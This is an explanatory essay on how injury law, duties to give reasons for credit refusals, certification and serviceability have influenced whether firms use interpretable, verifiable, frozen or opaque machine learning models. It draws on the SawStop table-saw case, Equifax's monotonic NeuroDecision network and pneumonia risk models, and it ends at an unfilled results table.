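# How liability, certification and maintenance have shaped industry's choice of machine learning methods

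## What courts, certifiers and repair staff ask of a learned model

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of past examples. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) compares two programs that choose students for a university. A programmer writes the first as a fixed rule that multiplies the test score by 10 and the grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the school, and admits the top 10 per cent. The second receives the same facts about each applicant, plus a record of past admissions, and training produces the rule.

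Banks score loan applicants with learned models, hospitals read scans with them, and carmakers have put them in engines. Engineers tend to compare such models by their accuracy on examples held back from training. A firm that sells or runs one also answers to people with other concerns: judges and juries after an injury, officials who must approve a product before sale, customers with a legal right to a reason, and technicians who must find out why a machine stopped. These demands may push firms away from models that nobody can read, as many people assume, but they could also have other effects. Most of the law behind them is older than machine learning.

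### The law of injuries, by way of a table saw

In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting wood on a small Ryobi table saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. His employer had bought the saw at Home Depot for $179. Osorio sued, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011). Much of the trial concerned the saw's lack of SawStop, a mechanism invented by Stephen Gass that senses contact with flesh, stops the blade and pulls it down into the body of the saw.

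Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. According to an essay in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Courts compare the company's conduct with a standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful firm would have done. In a negligence suit over a saw, the parties therefore argue about what the maker's engineers knew, tested and decided to leave out.

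Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm from a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. An NYU Law course outline lists *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) as the California case that held a power tool's manufacturer strictly liable. The doctrine fits most easily when a single unit departs from its design, which lawyers call a manufacturing defect. A saw that leaves the factory with a cracked blade guard is defective no matter how good the factory's inspections are. Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the courts' reasons for this rule: the maker is better placed to prevent the accident, it can spread the loss through insurance or prices, and an injured customer would struggle to prove what went wrong on the assembly line.

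A design defect is a fault in the blueprint, so every unit has it. Courts have used two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, as CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* words it, the plaintiff must show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would contemplate. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by considering a safer workable alternative. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law that binds no court, goes further and requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) reports that about half of American states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test. Sharkey adds that most courts now weigh risk against utility in some form, though few strictly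 require an alternative design.

Massachusetts juries balance five factors: the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, the mechanical feasibility of a safer design, the cost of that design, and its drawbacks. Gass testified that his mechanism would add less than $150 to the price of a saw, which could nearly double the price of a $179 model. Under cross-examination he agreed that the brake can fire when no one has touched the blade, particularly in wet or pressure-treated wood. Ryobi argued that Osorio had not offered a true alternative, because a saw with SawStop would be heavier, more expensive and less portable. The First Circuit held that the jury could weigh all of this. Osorio did not have to win on every factor, and the safer design did not have to be on the market already. The jury also put 35 per cent of the fault on Osorio, but this did not reduce his award because he had also won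 on a warranty claim, Massachusetts's equivalent of strict liability. The existence of a safer alternative still decides cases there. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Products liability* (2026) reported that the same court had partly revived a suit over a fatal accident with a laser-cutting system because the parties disputed whether a reasonable alternative existed.

Failure to warn covers risks that a user would not guess. A saw maker who knew that damp timber interferes with the flesh sensor but left this out of the manual could be liable even if the saw's design was sound. Sharkey stresses that the duty to warn can continue after the sale, once the seller knows or should know of a substantial danger.

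The distinction between design and manufacturing defects is hard to apply when the part that fails is a learned model, as it now can be in a saw. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* describes newer saws, from makers such as Altendorf and Felder, that protect hands with AI and camera-type sensing. Nobody can check a trained network against its specification the way an inspector checks a blade guard against its drawing, as Mazzarella and Metzger (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Product Liability*. A network's failure may therefore count as a design defect, whereas a faulty bolt would count as a manufacturing defect. For software sold without a machine, courts must first decide whether it is a "product" at all. Many American courts used to say no, and some now say yes. The European rules due in December 2026 treat software as a product,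 as K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes.

### Four pressures on the firm

Talk of "regulation" or "liability" often runs together four pressures that arrive at different times and land on different people.

An injury suit comes after the harm, and only if someone brings it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the plaintiff generally has to prove that a defect in the product's making, design or warnings caused the injury. If the plaintiff succeeds, the maker pays, and others in the chain of sale may pay too. Osorio also sued Home Depot, though the jury did not find it liable. A firm that licenses a model and then retunes it can expose itself to liability, and Mazzarella and Metzger warn that the retuning also gives the original developer a defence. Before an accident, a firm can only estimate its liability, and its engineers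 learn of that estimate through lawyers and insurers.

Some laws require firms to explain a decision even when it has injured no one. American lenders that refuse an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it is not enough to say that the applicant missed the passing score. The European duty is broader. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports the ruling that the customer had a right to know which personal data the firm had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not satisfy that right, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might.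 The duty falls on the firm that makes or scores the decision, even if it bought the model from someone else, and applies anew to each person affected.

Certification is approval by an authority, before sale or use, on evidence that a system meets set requirements. The maker pays for it before earning anything from the system. For learned systems in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control, which is a record of exactly which version is in service. Table saws face no such examination. The closest equivalent was a mandatory standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2023) proposed, which would have limited the cut to 3.5 mm when a blade met a test probe standing in for a finger. The proposal specified the result but not the mechanism, so a maker could have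 used an electrical sensor, a camera and a neural network, or anything else that stopped the blade in time. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2025) withdrew the proposal in September of that year.

Firms face pressure to make their systems easy to service even though no court or official enforces it. Serviceability is how cheaply staff can diagnose, repair and update a system once it is in use. The operator bears the cost of poor serviceability, as when a contractor's camera-equipped saw halts on every third board, but the maker's service department bears it while the guarantee lasts. Approval rules can add to this cost, because a repair to an approved model may also need approval.

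### Opaque, interpretable, verifiable and frozen models

Suppose a saw maker wants a model that decides when to stop the blade. The simplest candidate is a points table.

| Reading from the camera | Points |
|---|---|
| Skin-coloured surface | 4 |
| Object within 5 cm of the blade | 3 |
| Object moving towards the blade | 2 |

The saw stops when the score is 6 points or more. The scoring table is an interpretable model, meaning that its structure shows a person how each input affected the output. If a pale cedar board stops the saw, a mechanic can see that the board scored 9, and that without the 4 points for colour it would have scored 5 and passed. The table also reveals a worse fault, which is that a hand in a dark glove scores 5 as it approaches the blade, so the saw keeps running. Both the maker's engineers, before sale, and an injured worker's lawyer, afterwards, can find that flaw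 in the table.

A neural network trained on photographs of hands would probably miss fewer gloves. If its first layer has 1,000 units and takes images of 200 by 200 pixels, that layer alone has 40 million weights, because each unit multiplies every pixel by its own weight. The maker can print all of them and still not learn why the blade stopped. A model is opaque in this sense when the people responsible for it cannot tell from its parameters why it produced an output. Size is the usual cause, but Bathaee shows that a much simpler method, the support vector machine, can also be opaque. It separates two groups with a boundary, which is a line when there are two measurements and a plane when there are three. Nobody can picture the boundary when there are a thousand.

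Bathaee also separates "weak" black boxes, which an investigator can probe to get a rough ranking of the inputs that mattered, from "strong" ones, which reveal nothing even when probed. He concedes that both are idealisations. The saw's network would be a weak one, since a technician could mask parts of the image and watch whether the output changed. Such a test gives an after-the-fact explanation, which is produced by a separate method and may not match what the model did.

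A verifiable model is one for which someone can prove or exhaustively check a stated property. Imagine a tiny network that takes over once the camera has found a hand. Its inputs are the hand's closeness to the blade, c, and its speed of approach, s, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

h₁ = max(0, 2c − s)

h₂ = max(0, c + s − 0.5)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

and the brake fires when y is at least 1. The maker wants to prove that the brake always fires when c is 0.8 or more. Take the worst case for each part separately. The smallest possible h₁ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, for a hand arriving at full speed. The smallest possible h₂ is 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3, for a hand that is not moving. So y can never fall below 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the brake fires every time. The bound is pessimistic, because no hand is both still and at full speed, and the true minimum is 2.2. It clears the threshold anyway, and that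 is all the proof needs.

A patient reader could follow the calculation for two units. The same calculation works layer by layer on a network with thousands of units whose weights nobody can interpret, so a model can be verifiable without being readable. The slack tends to grow with each layer, so on a large network the calculation may fail to prove something that is true. When the inputs are few and coarse, the maker can test every combination instead of using algebra. Two sensors with 256 levels each allow 65,536 combinations, and a computer can run them all. Points tables are usually both readable and verifiable, and this one has only eight combinations to check by hand. A proof covers only the stated property. If the camera mistakes a gloved hand for wood, the worker could still lose a finger even though the theorem about c is true.

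A frozen model's parameters do not change after release unless the maker issues an update. The US Food and Drug Administration calls such models "locked". In an early discussion paper on learned medical software, the agency observed that the products it had allowed onto the market were typically locked, and that changes to them would likely need a new review. A model that keeps learning in use may give a different output for the same input than the version the agency examined. Freezing a model keeps its test results, and any proof like the one above, applicable to the product on sale, though it does not make the model easier to understand. Each result or proof holds for one set of weights, and someone must redo it when the weights change.

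### Three hypotheses about what firms do

The popular avoidance hypothesis holds that legal and practical demands drive firms away from opaque models. A lender cannot easily give reasons for a decision if it cannot extract them from its model, and a jury may be hard on a manufacturer that cannot explain why its saw failed. Mazzarella and Metzger leave open whether a deep neural network might be unreasonably dangerous by design, at least for some uses, because its workings are too hard to know and control. Bathaee expects that detailed transparency rules would in effect ban whole classes of model.

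Under the performance hypothesis, the same demands drive firms towards whatever works best, readable or not. The proposed saw standard limited the depth of cut. The risk-utility test also compares results, so if a camera network would have prevented injuries that the points table did not, the plaintiff's expert will argue that the readable table was a defect and the network a safer alternative. Opacity may even protect a firm from liability. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* reports that many tort scholars think it will ordinarily be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect when nobody can follow a system's decisions. Strict liability avoids part of that difficulty, and it seems able to influence design too. Bathaee doubts this because makers cannot take precautions against behaviour they cannot foresee, but a maker who cannot predict a single output can still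 count how often the saw fails to detect a hand, and Sharkey argues that the threat of suits is what gets makers to collect such information.

Osorio's case complicates the performance hypothesis. He alleged that the big toolmakers had all declined SawStop on a shared understanding that if one adopted it, the rest would face greater liability for not doing so. If he was right, liability held back the better-performing design, at least for a time. But he was a party to the case, and the jury also heard that Ryobi was developing flesh detection jointly with competitors.

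The adaptation hypothesis is that these demands change how firms build a model but not which method they choose. A firm keeps its neural network but freezes it, restricts it in training, adds a monitor, proves a bound on its output or explains its decisions after the fact. The law often leaves room for this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doesn't require a particular method for finding the reasons behind a low credit score, and Mazzarella and Metzger accept that exhaustive testing, monitoring and safety controls may be enough to make up for a network's opacity.

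The best evidence would come from a firm that uses the same data and engineers for two tasks, only one of which is subject to the demand. For example, a lender must explain why it refused someone a loan, but not why it didn't send them a brochure. If firms avoid opaque models when they face the demand, the lender should use a readable model for loans and an opaque one for brochures. If firms choose by performance, it should use the most accurate model for both. If firms adapt, it should use the same family of model for both, with extra restrictions for loans. Dates also help, since a rule cannot have caused a choice that firms had already made, as do design records and regulatory filings in which engineers gave their reasons at the time. It also matters how much accuracy a firm gave up, because choosing a readable model that is as accurate as its opaque rival is little evidence of the law's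 influence.

Computing cost, scarce data and habit can each lead a firm to choose a readable model even without legal pressure. A small table runs on a cheap chip that could not hold a large network. With only a few hundred examples, a simple model often does as well as a complicated one. Engineers also keep the methods they were taught, the tools they own and the designs that an authority has already accepted. Conversely, cheap chips and plentiful data can spread neural networks through an industry despite legal demands that slow their adoption.

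The record is also uneven, because firms rarely publish the projects they abandon and a settlement can end a suit before any court rules on the design. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that the American suits it surveyed over health-related AI were generally in early phases, with no findings yet on the merits.

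## Credit scoring: the duty to give reasons and the neural networks built to meet it

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants an explanation since the 1970s, long before any of them could have scored a loan with a large neural network. A lender who wanted to use an opaque method therefore had to find a way to meet this duty. The same banks also screen card purchases for fraud, which carries no such duty, so their methods for the two tasks can be compared, as with loans and brochures.

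### Scorecards and the law on refusals

A scorecard is an interpretable model that awards points for facts about a borrower and adds them up, much as the saw's table did for a camera image. Lenders usually derive the points by logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the odds that someone will repay. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, such as the number of missed payments, the method fits

ln(odds of repayment) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

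to the records of past borrowers. The lender then multiplies everything by a constant to get convenient numbers. With a constant of 57.7, for example, every 40 points double the odds of repayment, because 57.7 × ln 2 is 40. Each input has a single coefficient b, so one more missed payment costs every applicant the same number of points, and anyone holding the scorecard can see how many.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Amendments in 1976 added the duty to give reasons when a lender refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms. In its circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained that this duty discourages discrimination, because lenders know they must explain themselves,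 and helps applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes in their files.

Regulation B, which spells out the Act's requirements, requires lenders to give reasons drawn from the factors their system actually scored. A lender may not simply tick the nearest item on a sample form or leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the decision. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must list it, even if it seems odd. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which becomes important when the lender uses a neural network.

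The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the credit score itself. Turner and McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, quote its rule that the consumer must receive the "key factors" that lowered the score, at most four, in order of importance. A fifth may appear if the number of inquiries (other lenders' requests to see the file) is a key factor. Lenders call these short statements reason codes. Sending them is not enough to satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because a lender may have refused for something outside the score, such as income.

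This liability is statutory and has little in common with the law that decided Osorio's case. A lender breaks the rule by sending a wrong notice or none, and the applicant need not prove a defect or propose a safer design. A lender can't defend itself by showing that its model predicts better than a scorecard. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB rejected the excuse that a model is too complicated to understand and concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

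### How a scorecard produces its reasons

The industry's standard method is called "points below maximum". Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with a top score of 850 and refuses anyone below 680. An applicant has the following file.

| Input | Best value | Her value | Points lost per unit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 0% | 65% | 1.2 | 78 |
| Debts sent to collectors | 0 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
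| Age of oldest account (years) | 20 or more | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| Accounts with a balance | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Inquiries in the past year | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Months since last missed payment | 60 or more | 60 | 1 | 0 |

For each input, the lender multiplies the distance between the applicant's value and the best one by the coefficient. Her card use is 65 percentage points from the best value, so she loses 65 × 1.2 = 78 points. Her losses add up to 205, which gives her a score of 645. The four largest losses become her reason codes: card use, collections, age of oldest account and accounts with a balance. Inquiries come fifth and may go on the notice as the extra factor. If she pays her cards down to 30 per cent of the limit, she gains 42 points and passes with 687.

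The method changes one input at a time and holds the others still. In real credit files, many inputs change together, as Turner and McBurnett point out, because credit bureaus compute thousands of them from a few raw facts. For example, everyone who is 60 days late on a payment was 30 days late first. If a scorecard spread a 60-point penalty for lateness evenly over three such inputs, each would subtract 20 points and none would be among this applicant's top four reasons, although lateness as a whole would outrank collections. An unrelated input such as the age of her oldest account, which she can improve only by waiting, would stay near the top.

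When inputs overlap, a simple, readable regression can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Turner and McBurnett simulated 5,000 records with two closely related inputs that had the same true effect, fitted a regression, and repeated this five times. In one run the coefficients were −0.45 and 1.33. If the inputs had been two counts of late payments, that regression would have counted one of them in the applicant's favor.

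Scorecard developers deal with this by discarding inputs, which also loses useful information. They test each input with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the input's variation that the other inputs account for. Turner and McBurnett put the usual ceiling at 2 for cautious customers and 4 or 5 at the most, which means rejecting an input once the others account for somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent of its variation.

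Turner and McBurnett's explanation of why lenders put up with the loss is some of the better evidence for the avoidance hypothesis. They write that the industry read the regulations as requiring this style of modelling and built its scorecards accordingly, even though the Federal Reserve had stated that Regulation B "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis". By their account, a cautious reading of the law kept lenders with regression. As practitioners they are well placed to know, but they also work for Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, and were promoting a replacement.

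### A reason that lowers the score

A neural network copes better with overlapping inputs, and it can fit curves that a plain regression misses. The trouble is that each input reaches the score by several paths, and these can pull in opposite directions. Take a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1: c, the share of a card limit in use, and b, the share of a loan still owed. A lender would expect a rise in either to lower the score. Training has produced

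h₁ = max(0, c + b)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 + b − c)

score = 500 − 100h₁ + 250h₂

An applicant with c = 0.1 and b = 0.4 has h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.8, so she scores 500 − 50 + 200 = 650 and falls short of a pass mark of 680. The points-below-maximum method compares her score with the highest she could reach by changing one input alone. Changing her card use could raise her score to 685, at c = 0, so she loses 35 points on card use. Changing her loan balance could raise it to 740, but at b = 1, with the whole loan outstanding. She loses 90 points on the balance, so it becomes her main reason code, worded something like "proportion of loan still owed".

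She does the sensible thing and pays the loan down to 0.2. Her score drops to 500 − 30 + 150 = 620.

Equifax staff found the same fault in real data. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues trained an unconstrained network on 200,000 American consumers to predict who would fall seriously behind on subprime car loans. The network gave higher scores to people with larger sums past due. For one consumer, who still owed 98 per cent of an instalment loan, the top reason code was the loan balance, even though a higher balance raised the network's score.

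McBurnett and colleagues attribute such patterns to noise and to overlap between inputs. Some may be real, since a person with a large new loan has recently passed another lender's checks, but the applicant gets bad advice either way.

It is less clear whether the notice would be unlawful. In the toy example the loan balance was the factor that lowered her score most, and Regulation B does not require the lender to say in which direction it worked. Turner and McBurnett infer from the key-factors rule that reason codes should be "logical and actionable", but the rule's text does not contain those words. A misleading but literally accurate code conflicts more clearly with the law's educational purpose than with its text. Equifax nevertheless set out to build a network that could not produce such a code.

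### NeuroDecision

NeuroDecision is a neural network trained under a monotonic constraint, which means that raising a given input can move the output in only one direction. Turner and McBurnett presented it at a credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh in 2015, and Equifax launched it commercially in 2018.

To see how a network can obey such a rule, follow the paths. The effect of a path is the product of the weights along it. In the toy network, the loan balance reaches the score through h₁ with a product of 1 × (−100) = −100, as the lender expects, and through h₂ with a product of 1 × 250 = 250, the wrong way. For any network with one hidden layer, the slope of the score with respect to input j is

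∂S/∂xⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · φ′(zₖ) · vₖ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from the input to hidden unit k, vₖ is the weight from that unit to the score, and φ′(zₖ) is the slope of the unit's response, which is never negative for the usual kinds of unit. If every product wⱼₖvₖ for the loan balance is zero or negative, the sum cannot be positive for any applicant. Engineers often flip inputs so that a higher value is always better. Training the network without negative paths then guarantees that it is monotonic.

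Cutting the bad path from the toy network leaves h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − c). (A real developer would retrain with that path banned, because the other weights should adjust.) The applicant now scores 550, though the scale would need a new pass mark. Her loan balance lowers her score by 40 points and her card use lowers it by 35. Paying the loan down to 0.2 raises her score to 570. The network still has a bend that a plain regression lacks, because each percentage point of card use lowers the score by 3.5 points up to half the limit and by 1 point beyond it.

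As McBurnett and colleagues describe it, Equifax's rule is a little looser than a ban on every wrong-way path. It requires an input's combined effect over all its paths to match the direction analysts saw in the raw data before modelling. Equifax then checks the slope for every consumer in the sample, across the input's whole range. A ban would prove that the direction is right for every possible applicant, while Equifax's check covers only the consumers in the sample, though the practical difference may be small if the sample is large.

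Monotonicity also makes the reason codes easy to extract. Each input's best value must lie at one end of its range, so a developer can run the network on an applicant's file, run it again with one input moved to its best end, and take the difference, which is never negative, as the points lost. This needs no second model, and so meets Equifax's requirement that the model that produces the score also produce the reasons. NeuroDecision therefore has the one verifiable property needed for a refusal letter, but it is otherwise opaque, because nobody can read a credit decision from its weights when 30 or 56 inputs pass through hidden units.

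### What Equifax's comparisons found

Equifax first compared NeuroDecision with a logistic regression on the same 30 inputs. McBurnett and colleagues treated the regression as a possible proxy, a simpler model that supplies explanations for the network's scores. Consumers who scored 400 on NeuroDecision scored anywhere from 348 to 563 on the regression. The leading reason codes differed in content or order for 95 per cent of consumers. For one consumer, the regression's four main reasons all differed from the network's four.

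This is a fair warning about after-the-fact explanations. The CFPB also noted in a footnote to its circular that such methods only approximate a model and that a lender must be able to check the approximation. But the test was harsh, because Equifax counted any change of order as a mismatch and its regression predicted default directly. A proxy trained to copy the network's own scores might have followed them more closely. McBurnett and colleagues also report that the regression did not beat the network, but they do not give the size of the gap, which a bank would want to know before replacing a scorecard.

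The unconstrained network fitted the development data better than NeuroDecision but did worse on later data. McBurnett and colleagues say this happened in every comparison they ran, usually within a few months of deployment. They explain, plausibly, that a lender needs two years of repayment history to know who defaulted, so a model entering service has learned from an old economy, and fitting the quirks of old data doesn't improve its later predictions. They also report that 99.79 per cent of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed from NeuroDecision's, but this shows only that two different models gave different reasons. The examples with reversed directions are much stronger evidence that the unconstrained network was at fault.

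Equifax's third comparison tested NeuroDecision against XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, on 45,000 customers of a European lender. On held-out data, XGBoost had a Gini coefficient of 0.424 and NeuroDecision 0.421, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Given one defaulter and one reliable payer picked at random, XGBoost would rank them correctly 71.2 per cent of the time and NeuroDecision 71.05 per cent. XGBoost used 80 inputs and NeuroDecision 30. If the result holds generally, the constraint barely reduces a lender's ability to rank borrowers by risk.

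Equifax explained both models with SHAP, a widely used after-the-fact method that divides a score among the inputs using the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP measures each input's contribution against a reference score. Against an average score of 675, a consumer with 600 has contributions that sum to −75, some of them positive. These explain why he is below average, but not why the lender refused him. Someone with 700 who missed a pass mark of 720 would have contributions summing to +25. Against a top score of 850, the first consumer's contributions sum to −250, and in a monotonic model none of them is positive, so the largest losses can serve as reason codes.

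The method failed with XGBoost. Some consumers scored above the supposed maximum, and the model gave one of them extra points for having a loan payment that was large relative to income. But Equifax had not used XGBoost's option to impose monotonic constraints on its trees. A constrained XGBoost would have been the more natural comparison, and Equifax did not report one.

Equifax sells NeuroDecision, and its staff chose the data, built every model and wrote up the results. Outsiders cannot repeat the work without the credit files. An independent test would train constrained trees, constrained networks and a carefully built scorecard on the same data set, then compare them on data from a later year. Until someone publishes such a test, the arithmetic of monotonic paths is better supported than the claims about accuracy.

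Turner and McBurnett have themselves proposed loosening the constraint. Their 2019 method groups related inputs into concepts such as delinquency, gives each concept one reason code, and requires only that the concept as a whole move the score in the right direction. This lets the model use more of the overlapping data and deals with the scattered penalty described earlier. They claim that a consumer who acts on these codes will always gain. That seems hard to guarantee, because a single input may again have the wrong sign, and a borrower who improved only that input would lose points.

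### Card fraud, where no applicant is owed a reason

Card issuers were using neural networks daily a quarter of a century before Equifax launched NeuroDecision. HNC Software, a San Diego company, released Falcon in 1992, and large issuers adopted it over the following years. Falcon compares each purchase with the cardholder's habits and scores the likelihood of fraud. If the score is high, the bank blocks the purchase or phones the customer.

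Regulation B generally does not count a declined purchase as a refusal of credit, so the bank does not have to give the cardholder a statement of reasons. HNC's patent on the method nonetheless provides for reason codes alongside the score. These went to the bank's own fraud analysts as a starting point for their inquiries, so they only had to be roughly right. In 2002 HNC merged with Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, and the combined firm sold the same banks a points-based score for lending and a neural network for fraud.

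Fraud detection and credit scoring differ in other ways, so the contrast between them supports the avoidance hypothesis less strongly than it first appears. A cardholder reports a stolen card within days or weeks, whereas a bad loan may take two years to become apparent, so fraud models have far more, and more recent, examples to learn from. Thieves change their methods, which favours a system that can pick up new patterns quickly. A wrongly blocked purchase can usually be fixed with a phone call. Any of these differences could have led banks to use neural networks for fraud detection even if Regulation B had played no part.

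Equifax found that XGBoost and NeuroDecision performed almost equally well, which suggests that lenders working with ordinary credit data had little to gain from an unconstrained model in any case. The duty to give reasons probably delayed neural networks in lending, since practitioners say they built regressions because of it, but the length of the delay is unknown. The duty's influence on the form the networks eventually took is much easier to establish, because Equifax's staff discuss the monotonic constraint and the reason codes together and cite the statutes.

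### The rules at the end of 2026

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the proper use of the sample refusal forms. In the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought objected to guidance that adds to firms' compliance costs and wrote that the bureau had less need of guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement. He described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and did not discuss the reasoning in either circular.

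The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises borrowers' lawyers, noted that the statutes, Regulation B and its official interpretations had not changed. Those interpretations contain the core of the 2022 circular, including the rule that the reasons a lender gives must match the factors it actually scored. A lender with an unreadable model therefore has the same duty as before, but the federal bureau is less inclined to enforce it. States, other regulators and applicants can still act, though an applicant cannot easily tell when a plausible reason code is wrong.

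Other parts of the regulation are in dispute. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in October 2026 for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B. The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and would not have changed the duty to give reasons.

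Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A bank could do all of this with a completely opaque model, because it doesn't have to show customers how the model works.

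PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders may not legally consider. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders to give applicants additional disclosures when information such as a rental history comes from outside the lender's own files and the application.

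Bank supervisors also care about opaque models, because a bad one can lose the bank money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on testing and controlling models, known as SR 11-7. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, Congress's audit office found that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

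The new guidance is softer. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A regression scorecard and a neural network both count as models, but a fixed checklist that uses no statistics does not. Complexity raises a model's inherent risk, and the agencies expect more testing of complex models that matter to the business, so a bank that chooses a network over a scorecard can expect extra work. It need not be able to follow the network's internal calculations, however. Where studying a model's theory is impractical, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models. A bank that buys a score such as NeuroDecision should still understand its design and track its results, even if the seller withholds the code.

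The agencies' guidance excludes generative AI, which writes text, and agents, which take actions on their own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a coming request for information about them and rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that covers AI in credit decisions and fraud detection but is meant chiefly for generative systems and agents. Examiners may grade a system by the harm it could do, its authority and its human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

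European law goes further in requiring an explanation of the decision itself. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that producing a score can be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which concerned a €10 phone contract, added that a firm pleading trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. A list of four reason codes would probably not satisfy that ruling, because it does not tell the applicant how the factors affected the score.

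The court suggested showing the effect of different data. A lender can do this with any model, readable or not, by altering the applicant's file and running the model again. With the unconstrained toy network, an accurate answer would be that the applicant would have passed if she had still owed 60 per cent of her loan instead of 40.

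## Clinical advice software: a rejected neural network and an exemption for reasoning doctors can check

In the 1990s, a group of American researchers rejected their most accurate model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It was a neural network, and they could not see what it had learned. In 2016, Congress gave makers of medical software a legal reason to address this problem by exempting some programs that advise doctors from regulation as medical devices if the doctor can check the basis of the advice.

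### Which pneumonia patients to send home

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia must decide whether to admit the patient or send them home with antibiotics. Home treatment costs far less and is more comfortable for patients at low risk. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, tested whether learned models could identify these low-risk patients. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Each record held 46 facts, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that writes if-then rules, on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

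Each model had to pick the patients most likely to survive, and the team counted how many of those patients had died. Among the 30 per cent each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other at cut-offs from 10 to 60 per cent. The team calculated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to reliably distinguish logistic regression's error rate from another model's, depending on the model and the cut-off.

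The models differed much more in size. The network used all 46 facts and had about 600 weights, while one small regression needed nine facts and ten parameters, few enough for a paper guideline. Cooper and colleagues called the network's black-box nature a weakness because it is hard to inspect what a network has learned or add medical knowledge missing from the data.

The network did better on a second dataset. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used records from 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, and kept 686 for testing. The models predicted death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who came to harm above one who did not.

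| Model | AUC with 800 training cases | AUC with 1,601 training cases |
|---|---|---|
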